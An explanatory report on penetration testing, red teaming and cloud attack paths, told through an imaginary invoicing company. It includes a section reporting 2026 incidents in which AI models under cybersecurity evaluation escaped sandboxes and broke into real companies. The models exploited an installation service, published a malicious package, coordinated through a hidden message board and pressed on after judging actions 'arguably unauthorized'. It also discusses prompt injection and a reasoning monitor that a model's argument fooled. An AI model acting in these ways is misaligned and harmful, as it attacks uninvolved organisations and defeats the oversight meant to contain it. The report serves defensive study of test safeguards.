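# Red-team exercises and penetration testing of AI and cloud systems

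## What penetration tests and red-team exercises are

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. A red-team exercise is a simulated attack with a particular goal, such as reading the chief executive's email, and the staff who defend the system are usually not told about it. Companies, banks and governments commission both from outside firms or their own employees, and AI agents now do part of the work. The testers use largely the same techniques as real intruders, but they have permission under a written agreement (the rules of engagement) that sets out what they may touch.

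Security professionals use the terms "penetration test" and "red-team exercise" loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the American government, lists seven definitions of *penetration testing* in its *Glossary*, taken from its own and related publications. One definition covers examining the components of a single application, while another involves real attacks on live systems and data. NIST warns readers not to take most of the definitions in the *Glossary* as "official" or "preferred". A buyer therefore learns more by asking what a test is meant to find out than by relying on the seller's name for it.

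### The kinds of test

Larkspur is an imaginary company that sells invoicing software to small businesses. It has 150 employees and rents all its computing from a large cloud provider. It recently added an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their invoices.

The cheapest thing Larkspur can do is run a vulnerability scan, in which a program called a scanner compares the software versions and settings on each machine with a catalogue of published flaws. The next morning, Larkspur gets a long list of flaws ranked by severity. The list is a poor guide to whether an attacker could get in, because the scanner rates each flaw separately and does not account for mistakes specific to Larkspur.

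A penetration test shows what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. NIST's control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces, describes penetration testing as going beyond automated scanning and requires testers with demonstrable skill in networks, operating systems or applications. Testers use much of that skill to combine weaknesses. According to one definition that NIST collects, most penetration tests look for several vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. At Larkspur, a tester might notice that a forgotten trial website reveals the name of a storage folder, and that any logged-in customer can open that folder. The scanner rated the first fault as trivial and missed the second, but together they expose every customer's invoices. The testers spend perhaps two weeks on an agreed list of systems, usually with the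 engineers' knowledge, and report as many such findings as they can. If they report nothing, Larkspur has learned only that these testers found no way in during those two weeks.

Larkspur orders a red-team exercise to find out whether an intruder with a specific goal could succeed and whether anybody would notice. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so the exercise also tests staff and their habits. Under the control text that ATO Pathways reproduces, the attackers may therefore use email, telephone calls, personal conversation and looking over people's shoulders, as well as technical means. Because a red team needs only one route to its goal, it may leave many other weaknesses unrecorded, and its report should not be treated as a full list of them.

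*Get hacked by a pro* (Christiansen, 2023) describes an exercise by the security firm Mandiant that illustrates the difference. A client worried by news reports asked for an exercise aimed solely at the chief executive's email. Mandiant persuaded the client to widen it into an imitation of APT29, a Russian hacking group, with valuable intellectual property as the target. For the first few weeks, the client's staff and email filters blocked every attempt to get in. Then the red team switched from mass emails to targeting selected employees, took over one person's computer, and controlled the client's internal domain (the system that governs its accounts and machines) less than two days later. At that point it could have encrypted more than 90% of the client's systems. The intellectual property was protected by an additional login check, which the team passed by showing an employee a fake login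 prompt.

Christiansen concludes that such exercises are more effective than broad penetration tests. He heads a red team that sells them, and one success with one client is weak evidence for a general ranking. For a company that has never had a penetration test, the inventory from a broad test is probably worth more. His advice on unknown flaws is easier to accept. Nobody can rehearse a defence against an undiscovered vulnerability, so he suggests starting the exercise from a machine that an attacker could plausibly have taken over. A test that begins from access the organisation grants is usually called an assumed-breach test.

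Suppose Larkspur's red team copied the customer database and no alarm sounded. The next step is a purple-team exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together through one technique at a time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes purple teaming as collaboration between the red team and the defending blue team to find vulnerabilities and improve the response. The attacker copies the database again at ten in the morning, and the defender looks for an alert and finds none. They write a detection rule, and the attacker repeats the copy to test it. Larkspur learns which techniques its tools can detect, but not whether the night shift would have reacted, because the defenders in the exercise know the attack is coming.

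A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which nobody touches a computer. The entry for NIST's *tabletop materials* describes an in-person meeting of people who have roles in an emergency plan, where a facilitator presents a scenario and asks them questions about it. Larkspur's facilitator might announce that a customer has found its invoices for sale, and ask who has the authority to take the service offline. If the only person with that authority is on holiday, the exercise has exposed a weakness that no scanner would find.

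Finally, a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for weaknesses they report under published rules. It gives Larkspur the attention of many people with different skills over a long period, and Larkspur pays them for results instead of time. But Larkspur can't direct where they look, which depends on the rewards and their own interests. A month without reports may mean that the software is sound or that nobody looked.

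### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union.

People began testing computers by attacking them when many users started sharing one machine. Until the 1960s the military protected a computer mainly by locking it in a room. But a locked door could not keep one user from another's files on systems that served many users at once, some of them at distant terminals. In 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on the problem, and its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), outlines much of the later practice. Designers had learned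 that users chain together actions nobody foresaw, sometimes with disastrous results. The task force therefore wanted every certification to include a phase in which competent people, independent of both the design group and the operating agency, deliberately tried to penetrate the system. Ware added that some of these attempts should be unannounced if the information was sensitive enough. The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975.

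By then the Air Force had acted on the same idea. It wanted one computer in the Pentagon to serve users at every level from unclassified to top secret, and was considering Multics, a time-sharing operating system that Honeywell sold and that had a better reputation for security than its rivals. Between March 1972 and June 1973, two officers tried to break its security, using less than half of one person's working time. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) aimed to find just one vulnerability in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They guessed at a weakness, confirmed that it existed, practised the attack on an Air Force installation and then used it on the machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trying to stay unnoticed, as a real agent would.

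Karger and Schell succeeded in all three areas. In the hardware, one sequence of instructions skipped the check on whether a program had permission to read or write a piece of memory. The original design did not have this error. According to Honeywell, engineers introduced it in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every other site. One of the software attacks went wrong and crashed the machine, and the maintenance staff, unaware of the attack, blamed a disk error. Karger and Schell judged that Multics was much better designed than other systems of its day but still unfit for use where some users had no clearance. They also cautioned that a "tiger team", the older name for a group of hired attackers, can show that vulnerabilities exist but not that there are none.

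Soon after, *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) described a study of IBM's VM/370, an operating system that gave each user what looked like a separate computer, although all the users shared one machine. Clark Weissman, who devised the most widely used penetration-testing method of the period, later counted the study among those that had exposed general architectural weaknesses and so led to better designs.

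Weissman called his procedure the flaw hypothesis method. A functional test starts from a specification and checks that the product meets it, but nobody writes specifications for flaws, so the testers have to invent them. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides the work into four stages:

1. The testers study the design and list suspected flaws. Failures of similar systems, vague passages in the documents and places where two components meet are good sources.
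2. They rank the suspicions by likelihood and harm, check them on paper against the code, and run a live attack only where paper doesn't settle the matter.
3. They ask of each confirmed flaw whether it is one case of a wider fault, which gives them new suspicions to test.
4. They recommend repairs, or outside precautions where a repair is impractical.

At the computing centre's invitation, a class of twelve students at the University of Michigan used the first three stages on the campus operating system, which had about 25,000 accounts. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, explains one of the flaws they found. When a user's program called certain system routines, it supplied a list of memory addresses where the results should go. The routine checked that every address was in the user's own area before writing the results, but the list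 was also in that area and could be changed after the check. The students arranged for the first result to overwrite the second address on the list, so that the second result went into a protected region that recorded each user's privileges. Anyone who could write there could take over the machine. Once the students understood the fault as a gap between checking a value and using it, they found the same gap in several other routines.

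Weissman quotes a study in which testers using the method found more than twenty weaknesses in another IBM system in under ten hours of work. He insisted that testers look for flaws rather than "booty", because demonstrating a theft takes time they could use to find the next flaw. Modern penetration testers broadly follow that advice, but red teams go after the booty because their clients want to know whether it is safe.

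### What the cloud changes

Larkspur's provider divides its computers among customers who have no reason to trust one another, much as shared machines were divided in the 1970s, but on a vast scale. Each customer, called a tenant, has a share of the provider's systems that other tenants should not be able to see or enter.

Larkspur's engineers never handle the hardware. To create a database, they send an instruction over the internet to the control plane, the set of interfaces through which customers create, change and delete cloud resources and set permissions on them. A person with enough permission there can copy or erase everything Larkspur has without exploiting any flaw in its software, so attackers in a cloud often spend more effort on obtaining permissions than on breaking into machines.

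Permissions attach to an identity, an account that the cloud recognises. The engineer proves her identity with a password and a code from her phone. The sign-in service then issues an access token, a string of characters sent with each of her instructions. It lasts about an hour, and she doesn't have to sign in again during that time. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one from her laptop can use it without her password or phone until it expires.

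Software needs permissions too. The program that prints Larkspur's invoices has to read the customer database overnight, when nobody is there to type a password, so Larkspur gives it a workload identity, which is an account for software instead of a person. The cloud issues the program a token on request. An attacker who can run commands inside the program can usually get the same token and do whatever the program is allowed to do. Larkspur's exposure then depends on the permissions it gave the program, which could range from reading one table to administering everything.

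The cloud provider and the customer divide the work of preventing all this, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the software that keeps tenants apart and the control plane. The customer secures its accounts, permissions, settings and data, and the code it writes. The exact division depends on the service. If Larkspur rents a bare virtual machine, it must install the operating system's security updates itself. With a managed database, the provider installs them, and with a finished product such as hosted email, Larkspur is responsible for little beyond its accounts, settings and data. A customer that leaves a storage folder open to the public is responsible for that mistake.

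Karger and Schell could examine Multics from the processor up to the operators' routines. Larkspur's testers can't do the equivalent, because Larkspur has no right to authorise an attack on machines that other tenants also use. Its tests cover the parts of the system it is responsible for, and it relies on tests that the provider commissions for the rest.

### Two meanings of "AI red teaming"

People use the term "AI red teaming" for two different activities. In the first, testers attack an AI product. For example, a tester might write a sentence into the notes field of an invoice that Larkspur's AI assistant treats as an order, causing it to reveal another customer's bill. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input so that the system follows an attacker's instructions. In the second activity, the AI is the attacker, and the target may contain no AI at all.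 For example, Larkspur might give an AI agent a list of its cloud systems and have the agent look for a way in. Majumdar and colleagues treat the two separately. They define AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws in AI systems, usually with the developer's cooperation, and list "AI-enhanced red teaming" among the newer methods of ordinary security work.

From here on, "AI red teaming" means adversarial testing of an AI model or product, and "testing by AI agents" means using AI to attack other systems. A test can be both, as when an agent attacks Larkspur's assistant.

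People disagree about what the term covers even in its first sense. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few AI specialists without a military or security background had heard of red teaming. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the practice has since narrowed to getting bad answers out of a model, while failures in real use often arise from the product around the model and the people who use it. At Larkspur, the harm depends less on what users can get the assistant to say than on whether it has access to other customers' invoices, which a test of the model alone would miss. Majumdar and colleagues also want the red team to ask, before anyone writes code, whether a problem needs AI at all. That is a sensible question, but it belongs in a design review because there is no system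 yet to attack.

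## How a test is authorised and kept within its limits

Most countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, so a tester who breaks into Larkspur's customer database is in much the same legal position as any other intruder unless Larkspur has agreed to the test. The agreement protects the tester only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it and covers what the tester does. It also has to protect Larkspur, whose invoicing service must keep running during the test.

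### Setting up a test

Larkspur first has to decide what it wants to find out. The goal has to be more specific than "test our security", such as "find out whether one customer can read another's invoices through the AI assistant". The testers then know where to start, and everybody can see at the end whether they succeeded.

The threat scenario comes next, and describes the attacker the testers should imitate. A fraudster with a trial account, a dishonest employee and a foreign intelligence service start with different access and have different amounts of patience and money. The scenario also determines which methods the testers may use. If Larkspur is worried about fraudsters with trial accounts, the testers have no reason to telephone its staff and pose as the IT department.

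The scope lists the systems, accounts and data that the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. Listing cloud systems by account number is safer than listing them by network address, because providers reuse addresses. If a company deletes a server on Monday, another company's server may have its address by Tuesday, and a tester working from last week's list would attack the wrong company's server. Company names are even less safe to use, because two companies can have the same name.

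Larkspur also chooses how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test they get little more than the company's name. In a white-box test they get design documents, source code and perhaps a conversation with the engineers. A grey-box test is anything in between. Black-box testers spend days of paid time finding out what an engineer could have told them in an hour. That is worth the money if Larkspur wants to know what an outsider can find out, but for an ordinary penetration test, providing the documents is usually better value.

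A related decision is whether to assume a breach, for example by giving the testers an ordinary employee's account or a token for the workload identity that prints the invoices. This would save the weeks that Mandiant's team lost to its client's email filters, but Larkspur would not learn how likely an intruder is to gain that first foothold.

The rules of engagement put all this in writing, along with the dates and hours of the test, the addresses from which the testers will attack, and the methods they may not use. Most clients forbid denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails. The rules should also set out what the testers do if they find traces of a real intruder or a flaw too dangerous to leave until the final report. A person with authority over the systems signs the document, and testers who will enter buildings carry a copy with telephone numbers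 for contacts who can be reached at night.

When an exercise tests the defenders, only a few insiders know about it, usually including the head of security and a lawyer. This group is often called the control group or white team. When the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to alerts, reports an attack, the control group compares the time and address with the testers' log. Without that check, the SOC might call the police about the testers, or somebody might dismiss a real intruder as part of the exercise.

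The control group also needs a procedure for stopping the test that sets out who can order a halt, how quickly the testers must obey and who can let them resume. Some events should trigger a halt without discussion, such as an outage or finding that the testers are looking at another company's data. A control group could have told the maintenance staff that Karger and Schell, not a disk error, had crashed Multics.

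The testers then have to prove what they did without causing the harm they were hired to prevent. To show that they could read the customer database, they can retrieve an invented record that Larkspur planted there instead of copying real ones. They log each action with its time, encrypt what they collect and delete it by an agreed date. Finally, they remove the accounts, keys and programs they created and reverse any settings they changed. Larkspur should check this itself, because an intruder could use any access the testers forget to remove. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once got into an organisation through access that an earlier tester had left behind.

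A short scope for a penetration test of Larkspur's AI assistant might look like this:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain an invoice belonging to test customer B while signed in as test customer A |
| Scenario | A fraudster with a paid account and no inside help |
| In scope | The assistant, its database and its storage folder, all in Larkspur's staging account |
| Out of scope | Real customers, Larkspur's employees, the cloud provider's own systems, the AI supplier's servers |
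| Prior knowledge | Design documents and a list of the assistant's tools, but no source code |
| Starting access | Two test customers and, from day six, a token for the assistant's workload identity |
| Forbidden methods | Flooding any service, deleting data |
| Technical limits | Testers' machines can connect only to the staging account and Larkspur's telephone list; credentials expire on day ten; spending on the AI model stops at $2,000 |
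| Stopping | Either side may stop the test by telephone; testers halt within ten minutes; only the head of security may restart it |
| Evidence and clean-up | Testers collect planted invoices only and list everything they create; Larkspur's engineers check its removal |

The staging account holds a copy of the service with invented customers. Testing there can't expose anybody's real invoices, but the copy may differ from the live service in a setting that matters to the test, so the engineers should compare the two. Larkspur rents the model behind its assistant from an AI company, and the testers will send that model text meant to make it misbehave. The AI company may forbid this or suspend Larkspur's account when it notices the testing, so Larkspur needs to read that company's terms too.

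### What cloud providers let customers test

The large cloud providers let customers attack much of what they have built on the cloud, usually without asking permission first, but forbid attacks on the cloud itself.

Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for penetration tests on Azure, its cloud platform, on June 15, 2017. Customers may test Azure resources they own if they follow Microsoft's rules of engagement. *What is Azure penetration testing?*, a guide from the cloud-security company Wiz, summarises the main limits as staying inside one's own tenant and avoiding denial-of-service attacks. Microsoft's rules also cover other products, including Microsoft 365 and generative AI services such as Copilot. Microsoft holds testers responsible for any damage to its cloud or to other customers' data that results from breaking the rules.

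Azure has different rules in China, where customers need approval from support staff and must give at least seven days' notice. Azure China explains that a test can be indistinguishable from a real attack. The same page still includes a statement that customers need no pre-approval, but a careful tester would follow the stricter instruction.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists the products that customers may test. A 2022 copy of its testing policy includes virtual machines, managed databases, the Lambda service for running small pieces of code, and several other products. In 2026 AWS's documentation still limited testing to "certain services". For example, AWS does not support customer penetration tests of its contact-centre product, Connect Customer, because of the risk of damage, and tests that product itself.

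Even on permitted services, AWS customers may not flood a target with traffic or use Amazon's address-lookup service to list the names in a domain, according to a published summary of the AWS rules. To simulate a flood, a company must follow AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* and have an AWS partner run the test. An older version of the AWS policy, from 2019, required customers to check before testing that their tools could not cause a denial of service, and to pay for damage to AWS or its other customers. If somebody complains about a test, AWS forwards the complaint to the customer and expects them to explain the cause and prevent a repeat.

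Google has long told its cloud customers that they do not need to notify it before a test. They must follow its acceptable-use policy and keep the effects within their own projects, the units Google Cloud uses to group a customer's resources.

No provider lets a customer authorise an attack on the provider or on other tenants, partly because the customer can't consent on their behalf. Larkspur can consent to an attack on its own accounts because the harm would fall on Larkspur. But if its testers found a flaw that let them escape from its virtual machine into the physical computer underneath, they could harm that computer's other tenants, who haven't agreed to the test and whose rights Larkspur can't waive. A tester who suspects such a flaw should stop and report it to the provider, as Microsoft and AWS both ask.

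### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. According to the two testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, the contract authorised them to try to physically enter five locations. One night that September, police found them inside the Dallas County courthouse. According to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, six officers checked their story and told them they were free to go. The county sheriff then had them arrested because, in his view, the state had no power to authorise a break-in at a county-owned courthouse.

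Prosecutors charged both men with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, but dropped the charges in January 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the affair to miscommunication between the local police and the judicial branch. The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the county agreed to pay them $600,000 (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*).

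The settlement leaves open whether the state courts could authorise the entry alone. The practical mistake is clearer, since the courts gave permission without involving the owner of a building they used much as Larkspur uses a cloud. If the control group had included one county official, the sheriff could have confirmed the test by telephone, and his deputies would still have faced a realistic burglary.

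### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI developers test whether their models can hack so they know what protections a model needs before public release. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product, since those would hide what the model can do. The isolation therefore has to work, but in 2026 four developers reported that it had failed.

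On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The sandbox gave the models no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to it. The models found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in that service, got onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test.

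OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving each other messages in the software-installation service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among those 198.

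OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before Hugging Face was harmed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service down, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

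Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security team did not receive the alert that led to the source until July 19, and made the connection a day later. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. They had also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, according to Paubox. The agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services, with credentials that the account owners had left exposed, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

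OpenAI has since added more barriers between its sandboxes and the internet, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough for a model to get out. It also requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, it made that calculation after studying the incident, and an alert that reached the right people on June 27 had not stopped anything.

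### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises supplied by Irregular, an outside firm that builds cybersecurity evaluations. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the "flag"). Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

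The six runs made up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers who use the Python language install code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
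- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning identified the company as real.

None of the victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the package, but nobody had traced it to a test.

In August, while preparing records for the independent evaluation group METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. One recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

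Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the claim about the models' beliefs too strong because it relied on what the models themselves had written. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

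Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only real barrier. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and then set conditions for resuming them. Evaluators should keep the sandbox off the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and run a monitor that ends the exercise when a model leaves the agreed scope. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

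### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability to enter another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by CNN and cited in Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. In a statement reported in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular said that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. Irregular was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

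The Google case happened in May but became public only on September 18. Irregular was again running the test, and Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said in a statement that the model had thought the websites were within its scope and stopped each time it realised the companies were real (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Anthropic's revision is a reason to treat such accounts of what a model "thought" with caution until someone has tested them.

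Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on July 27, so Anthropic's search of old transcripts may well have brought the other cases to light. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, but did not think the matter required public disclosure. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had already called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Because several developers used the same supplier, one faulty set-up produced break-ins at three of them, which is a good argument for common standards.

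Nobody had authorised these intrusions, but it is unclear whether anybody committed a crime. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website. A developer that has a model attack a fictional company does not intend to hack a real one. The companies that were hacked may find this a weak excuse, particularly if it happens again now that developers know the risk.

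### Which safeguards still work for agents

Neither Larkspur nor an AI developer can authorise an attack on a stranger's server, whether a person or a program carries it out. How well a written scope works depends much more on who or what reads it. Human testers know they could lose their job or their liberty for leaving the scope, and they can ask when a target looks wrong. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents defined no scope, so the models had no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models were also wrongly told that they had no internet access.

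Better instructions would have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description is wrong, the model may mistake a real server for a simulated one.

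But an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A human red team knows that a colleague can't extend the client's permission. Software that controls agents should enforce the same rule by accepting changes of scope only through a channel the agents can't write to.

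The stop procedure needs the most revision. Human testers stop when someone phones them, and most would stop on their own if they found another company's data. Anthropic's agents ran for 10 to 34 hours at a time, and nobody was watching closely enough to interrupt them. Anthropic's new live monitor blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In the company's tests, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A different monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors should therefore also check where the traffic is going, because that check doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

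Agents also need a permitted way to give up on a task. If the target is switched off, a human tester reports it and stops, but agents often look for another route. Anthropic therefore tells evaluators to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

Logging carries over well from human testers to AI agents, since an agent's transcript records its actions in more detail than most human testers' notes. Transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct break-ins that the victims had never noticed. But nobody searched the transcripts until months after the earliest incident, so they didn't protect anyone at the time.

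Limits on the network, credentials and targets are the safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation is less reliable when the agent is skilled at finding flaws, as OpenAI's case showed, so a second barrier is needed in case the first fails. Some tests also require internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed on August 4, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

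If Larkspur wants an agent to test its live service, it can't fully isolate the agent from the network. It can still put the agent behind a gateway that connects only to Larkspur's own systems, and have an engineer check the gateway before the test by trying to reach a forbidden address through it. Larkspur can also issue credentials that work only on systems within the test's scope and expire when the test ends, and keep the switch that cuts the connection on a machine the agent can't reach.

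## How an attack moves through a cloud

An intruder in Larkspur's cloud will probably start with a support worker's account or a key that a developer left in public code, and will rarely have immediate access to the customer invoices. The harm depends on what the intruder can reach from there, so testers describe an attack as a series of steps from a foothold, the first account or machine the attacker controls, to a target such as the customer database.

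### From foothold to target

Suppose Larkspur's red team has to reach the customer database from outside. The team begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information before attacking anything. It learns the name of the cloud provider from job advertisements and reads engineers' social network posts about their work. It also finds an old public code repository that mentions a build service, the program that turns the engineers' code into a running product. Larkspur can't see this because the team is reading other companies' websites.

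To gain initial access, the team sends an engineer a link to an imitation of Larkspur's sign-in page. She enters her password and the code from her phone, the imitation passes both to the real page, and the team copies the access token that comes back. The team steals the token while gaining access, but in other attacks token theft is a separate stage, in which an intruder who already controls a laptop searches it for saved passwords, tokens and keys.

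The engineer's account can't read the database, so the team needs more privileges. The account can edit the instructions that the build service follows, and the build service can use a deployment role. A role is a set of permissions that an identity takes on temporarily, and this one allows it to install new versions of Larkspur's software. The team adds a step to the instructions, and the build service carries it out with the role's permissions.

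Larkspur keeps its experiments in one cloud account and its live service in another, so that a mistake in the first can't damage the second. But the deployment role has to install software in both, and the team uses it to move from the experimental account to the live one. Security staff call this lateral movement. The role can read the live account's database, so the team retrieves the planted invoice and stops. A criminal might also have used the control plane to create a new administrator or delete the backups.

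Real attacks are less orderly. Each new account gives the attacker more to search, and they may go back to stealing credentials several times before reaching anything valuable.

The client needs enough detail to retrace the route. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets out what a report must contain. The guidance from FedRAMP (2022) asks for a timeline, every test with its result, and evidence and a recommendation for each finding. It also asks for the "access paths", the chains of weaknesses that together lead to harm. Testers have to leave out or mask any passwords they found, even encrypted ones. For the attack on Larkspur, the notes and the matching controls might look like this:

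| Stage | What the tester records | A control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Which public pages and files gave away useful names | Removing internal names and keys from public code, though most of the rest will stay public |
| Initial access | The account, the time and the sign-in checks the team passed | A hardware security key, which won't answer to an imitation page |
| Theft of credentials or tokens | Where the credential was, what it opens and when it expires | Tokens that work only on the device that received them |
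| Gain of privileges | Permissions before and after, and the one that made the difference | A second engineer's approval for any change to the build instructions |
| Movement between accounts | Both accounts and the role that connects them | A separate deployment role for each account |
| Reaching the data or control plane | The planted record, or proof that the role could change settings | A deployment role that can install software but can't read customer data |

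Larkspur shouldn't rely on a single defence from the table. The hardware key would have stopped this attack at the sign-in page, but it wouldn't stop a thief who copies a token from the engineer's laptop after sign-in. It also doesn't help with workload identities, because software can't press a button on a key. Microsoft sells rules that restrict how such identities sign in, but CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use them, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026).

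### The ATT&CK catalogue

Two testing firms could describe the attack on Larkspur so differently that readers would not recognise it as the same attack. Most of the industry avoids this by using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as "credential access" or "lateral movement", and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Version 20, released on October 13, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

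According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cloud platforms are part of the general business catalogue rather than a separate one, and users filter it for the techniques that apply to them. MITRE's view for rented infrastructure covers virtual machines, storage, databases and services that run small pieces of code. Another view covers office products such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Larkspur's testers would need both, because an attacker can move from an employee's email to a database.

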